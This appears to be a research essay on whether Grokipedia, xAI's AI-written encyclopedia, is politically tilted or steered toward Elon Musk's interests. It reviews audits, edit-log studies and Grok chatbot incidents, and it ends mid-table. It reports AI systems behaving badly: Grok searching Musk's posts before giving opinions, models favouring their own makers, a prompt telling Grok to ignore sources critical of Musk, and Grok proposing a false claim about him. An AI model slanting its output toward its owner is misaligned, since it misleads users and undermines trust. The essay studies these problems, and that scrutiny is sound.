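The audits give very different impressions of how far right Grokipedia is, mostly because they measure different things.

| Audit | Text | Collected | Measure | Result for Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanger | Introductions on 11 topics | October 2025 | Taking sides on disputed questions | More neutral than Wikipedia |
| Eibl and colleagues | Full articles on 6 topics | November–December 2025 | Resemblance to left or right newspapers | Mostly left, but right of Wikipedia |
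| Hadad and colleagues | Full articles and introductions on politics and conspiracies | October–November 2025 | Supportive and hostile links, praise and disputes | Similar overall, with more praise for some Republicans |
| Vlahos and colleagues | Full articles on 1,394 politicians | March 2026 | Favour toward the subject | Less neutral, and kinder to the economic right |

Several of these results can be true at once. An encyclopedia's article on climate change may sound like a left-leaning newspaper because it reports what scientists have found, while its articles on conservative ministers are flattering. Sanger's result is also compatible, since an encyclopedia could be more neutral in its introductions to controversies and still favour one side's politicians.

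Another difference is that Eibl and colleagues chose issues that divide Americans, while about 95% of the politicians in the largest audit are from other countries. A party on the economic right in India or Brazil may have little in common with the Republicans, so we can't infer from the coefficient of −0.226 how Grokipedia treats American politicians.

The dates of these studies matter because Grokipedia's text changed. Sanger studied version 0.1, as did Hadad and colleagues, while Vlahos and colleagues studied version 0.2, after the rewrite began. Eibl and colleagues downloaded their articles around the time of the switch, so their small sample may contain both versions. Sanger's results may differ from those of Vlahos and colleagues partly because Grokipedia changed, but the two studies also used different topics, judges and definitions, so their results can't show whether it became less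 neutral.

Audits of introductions may also miss some of the differences. Eibl and colleagues found that the two encyclopedias were most alike in an article's early sections and grew less similar further down. Sanger's test and the measure of praise used by Hadad and colleagues therefore covered the part of the text that Grok had probably changed least.

Length can also affect the rating of a whole article. Suppose every 500 words have a 3% chance of containing a passage loaded enough to stop a judge from labeling the article neutral. A 15,500-word article, the average for these politicians in version 0.1, would have a 61% chance of not being rated neutral, compared with 33% for a 6,500-word article from version 0.2. Grokipedia could therefore appear to become more neutral just by getting shorter. Averages over sentences don't have this problem, but they can hide a single damaging paragraph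 in a long, otherwise fair article.

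## Testing for the owner's own preferences

A rightward shift has several possible causes, so a test for the owner's influence should use cases where his preferences predict a tilt that ordinary conservatism does not. For example, Musk has spent money to elect some Republicans and not others, and few conservatives care how an encyclopedia describes Neuralink, his brain-implant company.

Koch and Posztos ran the campaign-spending test as a small part of a larger study of American politicians. The test's result makes sense only when compared with the shift in other Republicans' biographies.

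### How the biographies of politicians lean

Koch and Posztos collected the biographies of 1,162 Democrats and Republicans from both encyclopedias on 11 and 12 February 2026. On 8 November, five days after the midterm elections, they collected them again and added 452 current politicians and candidates. The full sample of 1,614 people goes back to Andrew Jackson, and 959 of them held no office at the time of the second collection.

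They split each biography into sentences and ran every sentence through Political DEBATE, a classifier for political text. It estimated the probability that the author of the sentence supports conservatives and, separately, the probability that the author supports liberals. From the averages over each article they calculated

lean = P(author supports conservatives) − P(author supports liberals)

lean shift = Grokipedia's lean − Wikipedia's lean.

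A positive shift means that Grokipedia's article reads as if a more conservative author had written it. For example, Ohio's Republican governor, Mike DeWine, signed a law in 2019 banning abortion once a heartbeat is detectable. Both encyclopedias report this, but Grokipedia starts the sentence with "A longstanding pro-life advocate". The classifier's probability that the author supports conservatives is almost exactly 0 for Wikipedia's sentence and almost exactly 1 for Grokipedia's.

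If most sentences score that decisively, an article's lean is roughly the share of its sentences that sound conservative minus the share that sound liberal. DeWine's biography scores 0.056 in Wikipedia and 0.182 in Grokipedia, a net difference of about 13 conservative-sounding sentences in every hundred.

He is a typical Republican. In the February sample, 89% of the 572 Republican biographies and 53% of the 590 Democratic biographies shifted to the right. The average shift was 0.126 for Republicans and 0.001 for Democrats. The same politicians had almost the same averages in November (0.125 and 0.000), so the March rewrite did not change the pattern.

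In Democrats' biographies, the probability that the author supports conservatives rose by 0.044 and the probability that the author supports liberals rose by 0.043, so the two changes cancelled out in the average. In Republicans' biographies, the probability of supporting conservatives rose by 0.129, while the probability of supporting liberals rose by just 0.002. Grok seems to have made Republicans' articles more conservative and Democrats' articles more political in both directions. Pure amplification would have added almost only liberal-sounding sentences to Democrats' articles.

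Koch and Posztos also calculated the shift for all 98,013 biographies they could match, most of which are about people outside American politics. The average shift was 0.002, so the classifier doesn't detect a general conservative slant in Grok's prose. This check is limited because an article about a footballer, for example, has few sentences that could sound political.

### Amplification and a general move to the right

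For the 1,022 politicians who had served in Congress, Koch and Posztos compared lean with DW-NOMINATE, a left-right score based on roll call votes that runs from about −1 to +1. For each unit of the score, Wikipedia's lean rises by 0.210 and Grokipedia's by 0.437, or 2.08 times as much (95% confidence interval 1.99 to 2.17). The ratio is about the same among current members and is between 1.94 and 2.33 within each party.

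Subtracting one line from the other gives the expected shift for a politician with score x:

shift = 0.067 + 0.227x.

The first term is a shift to the right that applies to everyone. The second is amplification, which moves liberals left and conservatives right in proportion to how far they already are from the center.

| Politician | Score x | Amplification (0.227x) | General move | Expected shift |
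|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | −0.4 | −0.091 | +0.067 | −0.024 |
| Centrist | 0 | 0 | +0.067 | +0.067 |
| Conservative | +0.4 | +0.091 | +0.067 | +0.158 |

The shift is zero at a score of about −0.295, where 0.227x = −0.067. Articles about politicians to the left of that point move left, and those about everyone else, including mildly liberal politicians, move right.

Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia stretches the political spectrum rather than favouring a party. The stretching is clear, but their line also shows a partisan difference. The conservative and the liberal in the table are equally far from zero, yet the conservative's article moves more than six times as far.

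The size of the general move depends on where one puts the centre. Zero on DW-NOMINATE results from how the scale is built and isn't necessarily politically neutral. If the true centre were at −0.1, the general move would be 0.044, and if it were at +0.1, it would be 0.090. The slope would be the same either way. The general move would be zero only if the centre were at −0.295, which is about the score of a typical Democrat in the sample, judging by the party's average shift of zero.

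A steeper slope could also arise because Grok gives more space to politicians' positions, without taking sides. Suppose 10% of a conservative senator's Wikipedia article describes conservative positions, and the classifier scores those sentences 1 and all others 0. The article's lean is 0.10. If Grok devotes 20% of its article to the same positions, in equally neutral words, the lean doubles to 0.20. Koch and Posztos say that ruling this out would require people to label individual sentences. They found the same doubling in the third of pairs that were closest in length, but two articles of equal length can still give politics different amounts of space.

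Neither part of the line points to Musk in particular. He has no obvious reason to want the most liberal Democrats described as a supporter would describe them, and Koch and Posztos suggest that the model may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. They could not check whether other companies' models do this too. Musk would presumably want the general move to the right, but conservative sources would also produce it.

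### The campaign-spending test

America PAC, Musk's political action committee, reported more than $270 million in independent spending on the 2024 and 2026 elections. Koch and Posztos counted a Republican as backed by Musk if the committee spent at least $100,000 on the race, which gave them 27 candidates. They compared these with 31 Republicans in races that America PAC stayed out of but where other outside groups spent at least $1 million.

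Biographies of Republicans the owner backed shifted right by 0.172, and those of other Republicans shifted right by 0.156. The difference is 0.016, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.039 to 0.072.

This is fairly good evidence against heavy favouritism. Other Republicans' biographies shift right by 0.144 on average, and an extra shift of more than half that size for Musk's candidates is unlikely. But the test could easily miss smaller effects. The interval implies a standard error of about 0.028, so a true extra shift of 0.05 would produce a statistically significant result only about four times in ten.

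The comparison also doesn't account for how conservative the candidates are. On the fitted line, the whole difference of 0.016 would appear if Musk's candidates were 0.07 more conservative on DW-NOMINATE than the others. If they were instead 0.1 less conservative, ordinary amplification would have lowered their shift by 0.023 and hidden favouritism of that size. Adjusting for this is difficult because candidates who have never sat in Congress have no DW-NOMINATE score.

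This test would not detect steering that applied to every article. If xAI had told Grok to write favorably about Republicans, both groups would have benefited equally and the difference would still be near zero. Such an instruction could account for some of the overall shift of 0.067, which this test was not designed to explain.

Lean is also an odd way to measure favouritism toward a candidate. Omitting a bribery case would help a politician a great deal, but it would hardly change the article's lean if the missing sentences had no ideological tone. A donation is also a weak sign of personal feeling. A committee that wants a Republican majority puts money where races are close, so Musk may have no opinion about many of the 27.

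Koch and Posztos also found that Grokipedia edited 22% of the backed Republicans' articles during the campaign and 26% of the others'. This comparison adds little, because the freeze covered much of the 2026 campaign and Grokipedia did not exist during the 2024 campaign.

So the test makes one form of steering unlikely, but Musk had only a modest reason to want that form. Coverage of his reputation, companies and quarrels is a more promising place to look for steering.

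### What journalists found on Musk and his companies

Many reporters looked up Musk's biography in the first days after Grokipedia launched. *How Elon Musk’s Wikipedia-Alternative ‘Grokipedia’ Describes Elon Musk*, a TIME article reprinted by Nepal Page, reports that the biography had a section on controversies but did not mention the straight-arm gesture he made at an event for Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, which many viewers took for a Nazi salute. The German broadcaster DW noticed the same omission. The biography did include Musk's sleeping hours, morning doughnuts and Diet Cokes. The Verge's *Grokipedia is racist, transphobic, and loves Elon Musk* adds that the biography left out his father's interests in emeralds and called the family's wealth "relative affluence".

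The missing gesture is the strongest of these examples because someone could have predicted the omission from Musk's complaints alone. He publicly attacked Wikipedia in January 2025 for how it described the gesture, nine months before Grokipedia existed. But this is only one fact in one article. Grok may also tend to follow its subjects' own accounts of themselves, in which case articles about other people would leave out embarrassing facts too.

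The same biography contained a mistake that makes hand-editing less likely. It said that Vivek Ramaswamy took a more prominent role in the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, after Musk left in May 2025, but Ramaswamy had quit in January. Someone at xAI checking the owner's page line by line would probably have caught an error about his government job. The mistake doesn't rule out a general instruction to Grok to treat Musk leniently.

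Grokipedia's articles on Musk's companies and products were long and flattering. The Verge found that its article on Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, was four times as long as Wikipedia's. The article on Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company, was three times as long, and the article on the Cybertruck, Tesla's pickup, was almost twice as long. Grokipedia's SpaceX article described the company's environmental problems much more favourably than Wikipedia's did.

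In *Grokipedia's Article on the Cybertruck*, Landymore describes a section of the Grokipedia article that accused left-leaning outlets of exaggerating the truck's rust problems and cited discussions in owners' forums as support. The article claimed sustained demand for the truck in one place and attributed falling sales to softening demand in another. Tesla sold 5,385 Cybertrucks in the third quarter of 2025, 63% fewer than a year earlier.

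Two Grokipedia articles cover a person and a magazine that Musk has attacked. Parag Agrawal ran Twitter until Musk bought it, and the two had argued over how many of its accounts were fake. Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Elon Musk challenges Wikipedia with his own AI encyclopedia* (2025), a syndicated New York Times story, reports that Grokipedia's article on Agrawal featured Musk's side of this argument, which Wikipedia's article omitted. WIRED's *Elon Musk's Grokipedia Pushes Far-Right Talking Points* reports that Grokipedia's entry on the magazine included Musk's charge that it had become far-left propaganda.

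Musk has campaigned for years on pronatalism, the view that people should have more children. The Forward's *Musk created Grokipedia to counter bias* reports that Grokipedia makes a long case for this view. The criticisms come nearly 4,000 words later, along with evidence against them, according to the copy of the article in St. Louis Jewish Light.

Some of these cases distinguish Musk's own preferences from general conservative views better than others. The Cybertruck had become a political symbol by late 2025, so a conservative writer with no link to Musk might also have blamed left-leaning media for its reputation. Neuralink is a better test because few people have partisan feelings about brain implants. Tesla sells electric cars, so Musk's business interest would favour a stronger account of the dangers of climate change than many conservatives give. But The Verge found that Grokipedia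 glossed over the scientific consensus and emphasised the role of the media and activists in stirring up public alarm, which looks more like conservative politics than promotion of Tesla.

All of these checks were done on version 0.1. Монахова's *Grok снова начал проверять статьи в ИИ-энциклопедии Илона Маска* reports that Grok rechecked the article on Musk in September 2026, so the gaps may no longer be there.

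### The risk in picked examples

A journalist writing about Grokipedia's oddities will naturally quote the oddest passages. Suppose 40 articles relate to Musk, and Grok's tone toward him varies among them by chance, with no favouritism on average. The three most flattering will still average about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean. A story based on those three would look like convincing evidence of favouritism, even though all its facts were correct.

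This matters more for an article on a magazine or a former executive than for Musk's biography, which was the obvious page to check and which several newsrooms checked independently. Musk has insulted many people, and nobody has counted how many of their articles don't mention him.

The examples also lack a baseline. Grok greatly expands many articles that are short in Wikipedia, so an Optimus article four times as long as Wikipedia's may not show special attention. A better test would compare it with Grokipedia's articles on other companies' humanoid robots. Flattery needs a baseline too. Adair wrote that Grokipedia's articles in general read as if Grok had trained on "too many online resumes and corporate memos". Prospect's writer found that Grokipedia cited his personal website heavily. If it also relies heavily on companies' websites, Ford and Boeing will get articles that sound like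 press releases too.

Models that Musk doesn't own can also write this way. LLMpedia's encyclopedia article on the Tesla Cybertruck, written by OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, introduces the truck as "a distinctive entrant in the automotive and energy markets". One sentence is weak evidence, but it suggests that some of the promotional tone may come from language models in general.

### A test with a fixed list and matched controls

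Researchers could avoid cherry-picking examples by publishing their list of articles before reading any of them. A mechanical rule for choosing the articles is better than judgement. Researchers could take the names of subsidiaries, products and competitors from the reports that Tesla and SpaceX file with the American securities regulator. For people and causes, they could include everyone Musk criticised by name in a fixed set of posts and every policy he endorsed that most of his own side opposed.

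Each article on the list would then need a partner that resembles it in everything except its connection to Musk.

| Articles on the list | Matched controls | What the owner's influence predicts |
|---|---|---|
| His companies and their products | Similar companies and products that he doesn't own | More favourable than the controls, relative to Wikipedia |
| Rivals such as OpenAI and Blue Origin | Companies of similar size in fields where he has no business | Less favourable than the controls |
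| People he has quarrelled with | People with similar careers whom he has ignored | More criticism, especially his own |
| Positions he shares with few conservatives | Positions most conservatives hold and he rarely mentions | A move toward his position, even where it is unpopular on the right |

Good partners would match on the length of the Wikipedia article, its number of references and the amount of bad press, because Grok's rewriting already varies with the first two. The effect of interest is then

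(G − W for Musk's companies) − (G − W for matched companies),

where G and W are the average tone in Grokipedia and Wikipedia. With invented numbers, suppose Wikipedia rates Musk's companies at −0.2 and Grokipedia rates them at +0.5, a gap of 0.7. If the matched companies go from −0.1 to +0.4, their gap is 0.5, and only 0.2 is special to Musk. A spot check would have reported the full 0.7.

People could dispute tone ratings by questioning the raters, so it would help to count facts as well. For example, American regulators publish vehicle recalls. The Cybertruck had been recalled eight times when Landymore wrote, and a researcher could check what share of those recalls the encyclopedia's Cybertruck article mentions, then do the same for other electric pickups. Court records and workplace safety fines would work similarly for SpaceX and Neuralink. The journalists complained most about omissions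 of this kind, which can't be detected by measuring the political lean of sentences.

The number of available articles limits what such a study could find. The study needs about 16/d² articles in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between them. That is 64 per group for half a standard deviation and 256 for a quarter. Musk's companies and main products probably have a few dozen substantial articles in total, so the study could detect obvious favouritism but would miss subtle favouritism.

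No published study appears to have tested Grokipedia for its owner's own preferences. The closest work, Finke and Casper's *Corporate Loyalty* (2026), tests chatbots. They registered their method in advance, gathered 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies, and had 21 of those companies' models discuss the stories in response to 25 kinds of question. Other models then scored how favourable each answer was. Every company's models discussed stories about all seven companies, so Finke and Casper could subtract the effect of a mild story or of a model that is upbeat about everything. The remainder is each company's *partiality*, the extra favour its models show it. A value of 1 would mean that a model is as favourable as possible to its own company and as unfavourable as possible to the rest.

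| Company | Partiality | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

Grok's partiality was the largest by a clear margin, at about 0.6 points on the judges' five-point scale, and all three Grok models showed it. The models didn't favour their own makers when they graded answers, so biased judging doesn't explain the result. Grok can therefore show the kind of bias that the journalists described. But answering a question about a news story is a different task from writing an encyclopedia article, and the stories were about xAI, so the result doesn't necessarily apply to encyclopedia articles, or to topics such as Tesla and Musk's old quarrels.

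Finke and Casper leave the cause open. A company might train its model to protect it, either deliberately or by accident, for instance by training on its own employees' cheerful writing. The tendency might also arise without such training. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) gives some support to the last possibility. In its experiments, models preferred whichever company went with the identity they had been given. When the researchers told them that they were "Kingo", an invented model, they strongly preferred Ramp AI, its equally invented maker.

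Not every model shows this kind of bias toward its owner. *Value Leakage* (2026) gave models the same post with different company names attached and asked them to estimate how likely language models were to lead to human-level AI by 2035. Attaching OpenAI's name did not change the estimates given by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

Comparing results across Musk's companies could help separate self-preference from the owner's wishes. A model that favours its maker because it identifies itself as Grok should favour xAI, and perhaps SpaceX since the takeover. Self-preference would not explain favouring Tesla or Neuralink, which did not make the model and matter mainly to Musk. If the model favoured those two over their matched controls as much as it favoured xAI over its own, self-preference would be a poor explanation for the results.

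## Evidence from prompts, edit records and statements

Even a careful comparison of articles would not show whether anyone at xAI intended a tilt. Records of how the company makes Grokipedia could settle that. A prompt telling Grok to play down problems at Tesla, for instance, would be direct evidence of intent. xAI keeps most such records private, so outsiders have to rely on Musk's remarks, a log of suggested edits, a few stray sentences in articles and what they know about the Grok chatbot.

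### Musk's account of the first version

Musk said on a podcast that Grok revised Wikipedia's top million articles, which is still the fullest description of how Grokipedia was made. His account fits the site's size at launch and its focus on popular subjects, but how much research Grok did for each article is in doubt. Tuquero (2025), in *Musk’s AI-powered Grokipedia*, reports that a plagiarism checker found a 96% match between the two encyclopedias' articles on the weekday Monday. Wikipedia's version had 22 references, and Grokipedia's had none apart from a notice crediting Wikipedia.

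Musk named no political side when he described the instructions, and people of any politics could endorse fixing mistakes and adding context. But he was summarising the instructions in conversation, and the full prompt may have been much longer. The result also depends on what xAI told Grok to count as a mistake.

Musk's explanation for the late launch is better evidence of intent. WIRED's *Elon Musk's Grokipedia Pushes Far-Right Talking Points* quotes him as saying that his team needed the time to "purge out the propaganda". If that is true, someone at xAI read the drafts, disliked their politics and changed something before the public saw them. Given his opinion of Wikipedia, the change was probably toward his own views. But the software may have been late, and this was a more attractive excuse. Drafts from before the delay would show what the extra work removed, but none have become public.

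### Who proposes and approves changes

Grokipedia's suggestion system produces a more detailed record. A reader highlights a passage, clicks "Suggest Edit" and summarises the change, and can also add new wording and sources, according to The Verge's *Grokipedia update editing mess*. For *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, Hadad and colleagues downloaded 13,116 suggestions that 4,506 authors had made on 4,730 pages by 24 November 2025, along with Grok's written feedback. This feedback gives reasons for individual decisions, but LSE Impact Blog's *Grokipedia falls flat but AI is already rewriting Wikipedia* (2025) complains that users can't see Grok's general criteria.

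The Tow Center analysed the log through January 2026. Its results appear in CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026), published by the Columbia Journalism Review. Grok's own suggestions rose sharply in December and came to make up more than three-quarters of the total. Grok accepted two-thirds of its own suggestions and 70% of those from people, so it was not especially lenient toward itself. If 76% of suggestions came from Grok, its share of the accepted ones was

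(0.76 × 0.67) / (0.76 × 0.67 + 0.24 × 0.70) = 0.75.

The model therefore both suggested and decided on about three in four of the changes that went through the log. DiResta and Robertson later calculated that Grok's automated accounts made 57.8% of suggestions, but their count covered a longer period, including months after those accounts had stopped making them.

Thirteen people made 42.6% of the human suggestions in DiResta and Robertson's data, and the most active of them submitted more than 8,000 corrections across 4,000 pages. If those 13 people shared a political outlook, they could tilt thousands of articles without anyone at xAI intending it, and the tilt might not reflect what most readers want.

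On 31 January 2026, the day after the American government released a batch of files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, Grok proposed adding to Musk's biography that the files had never mentioned him, though they mentioned him several times. CJR reports the proposal but not whether Grok accepted it. One would expect a false statement in the owner's favour on his own page if Grok had been steered, but also if it had picked up a denial from X. The Tow Center found that Grok's suggestions seemed to draw on the news and trending topics there. Musk owns X too, so what X promotes could influence the encyclopedia without leaving any trace of him in the log.

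Another example looks like sensible editing. Grok proposed adding to the article on Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic congresswoman, that she had refused an interview with the Fox News host Jesse Watters over what she called his "sexually exploitative rhetoric". It then rejected the proposal, partly because the addition would "dilute focus on notable events". Whether this is fair depends on how Grok treats equally minor quarrels involving Republicans, and the Tow Center's published results don't include that comparison.

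The log is large enough to make it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between acceptance rates of 70% and 60%, a researcher needs about

16 × 0.65 × 0.35 / 0.10² = 364

suggestions in each group, and DiResta and Robertson's data contain 225,496. The harder problem is that suggestions about Republicans and Democrats may differ in quality. If one party's critics cite blogs and the other's cite court records, a fair reviewer would accept them at different rates. Submitting equally well-sourced facts about politicians of both parties would avoid this, much as Kalla and Aronow did with senators' Wikipedia biographies. It would not take a large team. Savage (2026), in *Fixing Grokipedia’s Fake News*, describes one curious Wikipedia editor who had submitted more than 100 suggestions to Grokipedia on her own.

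### Errors in the log

The log has errors that any analysis has to allow for. It contains only 104 suggestions for a ten-day period in early November 2025. Hadad and colleagues think xAI may have restricted the feature or recorded the suggestions later.

The false rejections that followed the mass rewrite of March 2026 did more damage. The Tow Center's archive shows ten approved suggestions from launch week for the article on the actress Prunella Scales. By summer the live site listed nine of them as rejected, although the article seemed to contain the changes.

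These false rejections could look like political bias. Suppose Grok originally accepted 70% of suggestions on every subject. If the rewrite broke the link for 40% of accepted suggestions on political articles and 10% on sports articles, the acceptance rates in the live log would be 42% for politics and 63% for sports. A researcher would conclude that Grok had rejected more political suggestions, when it had only rewritten more of the political text. The Tow Center's older copy is safer to use for the months it covers.

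Outsiders also lost their easiest way to make new copies. The Tow Center had collected its data from a public feed of edits, which worked on 12 January but returned an error page by 5 March. When Grokipedia resumed editing in the autumn, version 0.3 added a redesigned page for live edits, according to IT之家's *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026).

### Testing whether Grok was avoiding political topics

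DiResta and Robertson began their study because suggestions that Grok would once have handled in minutes had been waiting for more than six weeks. They first wondered whether Grok was avoiding sensitive topics, so they submitted a simple, well-documented fact, that SpaceX had sold shares to the public. That suggestion stayed "in review", as did other readers' versions of it, some sent the day after the sale.

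This did not settle the question, because SpaceX belongs to Musk and a filter protecting his companies could have delayed even a harmless update. They needed pages with no connection to him, preferably popular ones, where Grok was most likely to be active.

Grokipedia has no public ranking of its articles, but its search box suggests the most-viewed pages whose titles contain the word typed. DiResta and Robertson took the 10,000 most common words in the titles of 5.9 million pages and used a program to enter each one in the search box. They collected more than 300,000 pages this way, of which 34,519 had at least one suggested edit.

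Suggested edits had stalled everywhere, regardless of subject. On the article about ChatGPT, Grok had approved 12 suggestions on 24 April, the day they arrived, but had decided nothing submitted since. Suggestions were also stuck on the most prominent political articles, for both parties, and on the article about a second-division football club, which a political filter would not have held up.

DiResta and Robertson also considered whether junk suggestions had overwhelmed the system. About 97% of the suggestions were tagged as factual updates, and Grok had approved 76.5% of these before the freeze. Grok stopped making its own suggestions in stages between March and mid-April, before decisions on readers' suggestions stopped. It looks like xAI was winding down the whole process, though DiResta and Robertson could not tell whether it was preparing a major revision or giving up.

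The study makes a good case that the freeze wasn't political. Its sample favours popular pages, but there is little reason to think that Grok was still active on obscure ones, and archived copies of the articles also showed no changes. The study does not test whether Grok's decisions before the freeze were fair.

In the study's data, people kept submitting about 216 suggestions a week after April, or roughly 3,100 by early August, but 13,002 were waiting by then. Unless the two figures cover different pages, nearly 10,000 suggestions must already have been undecided when the freeze began, although the median decision had once taken about three minutes. If these older suggestions were mostly about politics or Musk's companies, that would be a sign of selective silence, whereas an even spread across topics would probably mean Grok had just fallen behind.

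### Text that leaked into an article

Language models sometimes leave working notes in finished text. Grokipedia's article on the Spanish-language Wikipedia contained the words "Wait, no, can't cite Wiki". 404 Media's *Grokipedia Is the Antithesis of Everything That Makes Wikipedia Good* (2025) takes this as a sign that xAI had programmed Grok not to link to Wikipedia. The Grokipedia article still cited pages from Wikipedia's parent organisation, but without working links.

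Leaked text is useful because nobody wrote it for the public. But this leak is only Grok's remark about a rule against using Wikipedia as a source, and models' descriptions of their own instructions can be wrong. Such a rule would also look politically neutral. Wikipedia's editors have the same rule, because an encyclopedia can't verify a claim by citing itself or its copies. Musk may have wanted the rule because he distrusts Wikipedia, or xAI's engineers may have wanted it for the same reason as Wikipedia's editors.

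A rule against particular news outlets would be more revealing, but nobody has reported a leaked one. In *Grokipedia mockery, pt. 2*, aionwikipedia, a blogger who follows AI and Wikipedia, relays a Wikipedia editor's informal count in which Grokipedia cited *The New York Times*, CNN, *The Guardian* and Reuters far less often than Wikipedia did. But Grokipedia cited the American public broadcaster NPR slightly more often, even though Musk has called for the government to defund it. This is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest a simple blacklist of outlets Musk dislikes.

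Researchers with copies of the whole site could search systematically for leaks, using phrases such as "wait, no" or "the instructions". A single example found by chance doesn't show how common leaks are, or whether any of them mention Musk.

### The chatbot's prompts

More is known about how xAI has instructed the Grok chatbot, because the company has published some of the chatbot's system prompts since May 2025 and has had to explain several embarrassing failures.

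| When (2025) | What Grok did or read | xAI's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| February | Its prompt told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation | An employee changed the prompt without approval |
| May | It brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts | Someone made an unauthorised change to the prompt |
| Early July | It praised Hitler in posts on X | Outdated code added instructions and made Grok copy extremist users |
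| Mid-July | Grok 4, a new model, searched for Musk's posts before giving opinions | The model reasoned that it should match its maker's views |

The February instruction is the most direct evidence in the table, because it protected Musk by name. xAI removed it after users noticed it. If the company's account is right, an employee tried to help Musk without being asked. Whether or not Musk ordered it, the instruction would have slanted Grok's answers in his favour.

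In May, xAI said that the change had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and had violated its policies. It did not name the person responsible. Musk grew up in South Africa and has often said that white farmers there face genocide, so the topic is more closely associated with him than with most American conservatives. The topic was also in the news because the Trump administration had just admitted a group of white South Africans as refugees. The incident doesn't prove that Musk was involved, but it shows that one person with access could change Grok's politics overnight. People noticed only because the result was so clumsy, and a subtler instruction might have lasted much longer.

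After May, xAI promised to publish the chatbot's prompts. Outsiders could then see in them that new lines had appeared shortly before the July failure. One told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could support them well, and xAI removed it on 8 July, the day of the posts about Hitler. Four days later, xAI blamed a different set of instructions, which it said had come from outdated code and had been active for 16 hours. If so, Grok was also receiving instructions that were not in the published prompt.

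One company can also give the same model very different instructions for different products. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that the chatbot's website exposed the prompts for several of its characters, including a conspiracy theorist instructed to convince users that "a secret global cabal" controls the world. Neither that prompt nor a balanced one for the chatbot would show whether Grokipedia's prompt is balanced.

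### How an instruction against bias can create a tilt

Another line in the July prompt told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. That instruction could tilt an article, even if its writer believed it would make Grok fairer, because the model then has to get its information from other sources.

Suppose an article on a company draws on six press reports, with an average tone of −0.3, and four of the company's own statements, with an average tone of +0.5. With equal weights, the article's tone is

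(6 × −0.3 + 4 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.02,

which is almost neutral. If the model gives the press half as much weight, the tone becomes

(3 × −0.3 + 4 × 0.5) / 7 = 0.16.

The article now presents the company favorably, though the instruction didn't mention the company. If the press reports were unfair, the second version might be more accurate.

According to Prospect, Musk's statements about his own motives can take the place of reporting on them because Grokipedia accepts self-published sources. Such a rule would help anyone who publishes a lot and gets bad press. Few people fit that description as well as Musk, so the rule could favour him even if nobody at xAI planned that.

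### Grok 4 and Musk's posts

Soon after Grok 4 came out on 9 July 2025, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. The programmer Simon Willison asked it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Its visible notes showed that it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject before answering "Israel".

Willison found nothing in the system prompt that told Grok to do this. He guessed that Grok did so because it could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner. xAI gave much the same explanation a few days later and added an instruction for Grok to base its answers on its own analysis, not on Musk's stated beliefs.

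If this is true, Grok can lean toward its owner's opinions without anyone instructing it to. That would be slant in the owner's favour, but not owner-directed steering unless xAI knew about the behaviour and kept it. Willison could tell the difference because Grok displayed its searches, which someone reading only the answer would not see.

Grokipedia doesn't show readers the searches behind an article. Its first version rarely cited Musk's X account, but Grok could have read his posts and cited other sources. The chatbot looked up Musk's posts when someone asked for an opinion, and it may never do so when instructed to write an encyclopedia article.

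### Answers before and after Musk's complaints

The best evidence that Musk has deliberately changed Grok's politics comes from comparisons of its answers from different dates. In an analysis cited by CJR, *The New York Times* concluded in September 2025 that he had made such changes case by case.

On 10 July 2025, Grok told a user on X that the biggest threat to Western civilisation was polarisation fuelled by misinformation. Musk apologised for the "idiotic response" and said he would fix it in the morning. The next day, Grok answered the same question with low fertility rates, which Musk has warned about for years. This sequence is close to ideal for detecting an owner's influence, because Musk publicly objected to a specific answer and promised to change it, and the new answer matched an opinion more typical of him than of conservatives in general.

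Some doubt remains. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so one answer from each day is a small sample. xAI had also just released Grok 4, which could explain the change. And because Grok can search X, it may have found Musk's complaint and adjusted its answer without anyone at xAI changing the system. Asking the question 50 times on each day, with search turned off, would have addressed the first and third problems. Still, Musk said he would fix the answer, and the simplest explanation is that he or his staff did.

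*The Times* also asked different versions of Grok 41 political questions. By 11 July, its answers had moved right on more than half of them, especially on government and the economy, and left on about a third, mostly on social issues. If 22 moved right and 13 left, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven nearly one time in five, so the overall count is weaker evidence than the fertility example. The leftward moves also suggest that xAI's control was imprecise, since Musk did not obviously want them.

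All this makes it more plausible that xAI would steer Grokipedia, because the company has the means and Musk has shown he is willing to interfere. But it is not evidence that any particular article was steered. Musk may never see a given sentence in one of 6 million articles, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer gets attention on X within minutes.

### Voting recommendations

*Ask a Model to Take a Side*, a study of the 2026 midterm elections, shows how hard it is to trace a strong political lean to instructions, even with access to the model. The research group Convovo, working with Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, published it on 21 October. In *AI也有政黨傾向？*, the Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) recalculated the main results from the published data.

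Convovo asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 races for Congress and governor. It used the companies' APIs with web search turned on, asked about each race three times, and told the models to name one candidate without hedging. The prompt named the race but not the candidates.

| Answer | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Republican | 29 | 952 |
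| Refusal | 313 | 375 |
| Anything else | 13 | 24 |
| Total | 1,437 | 1,437 |

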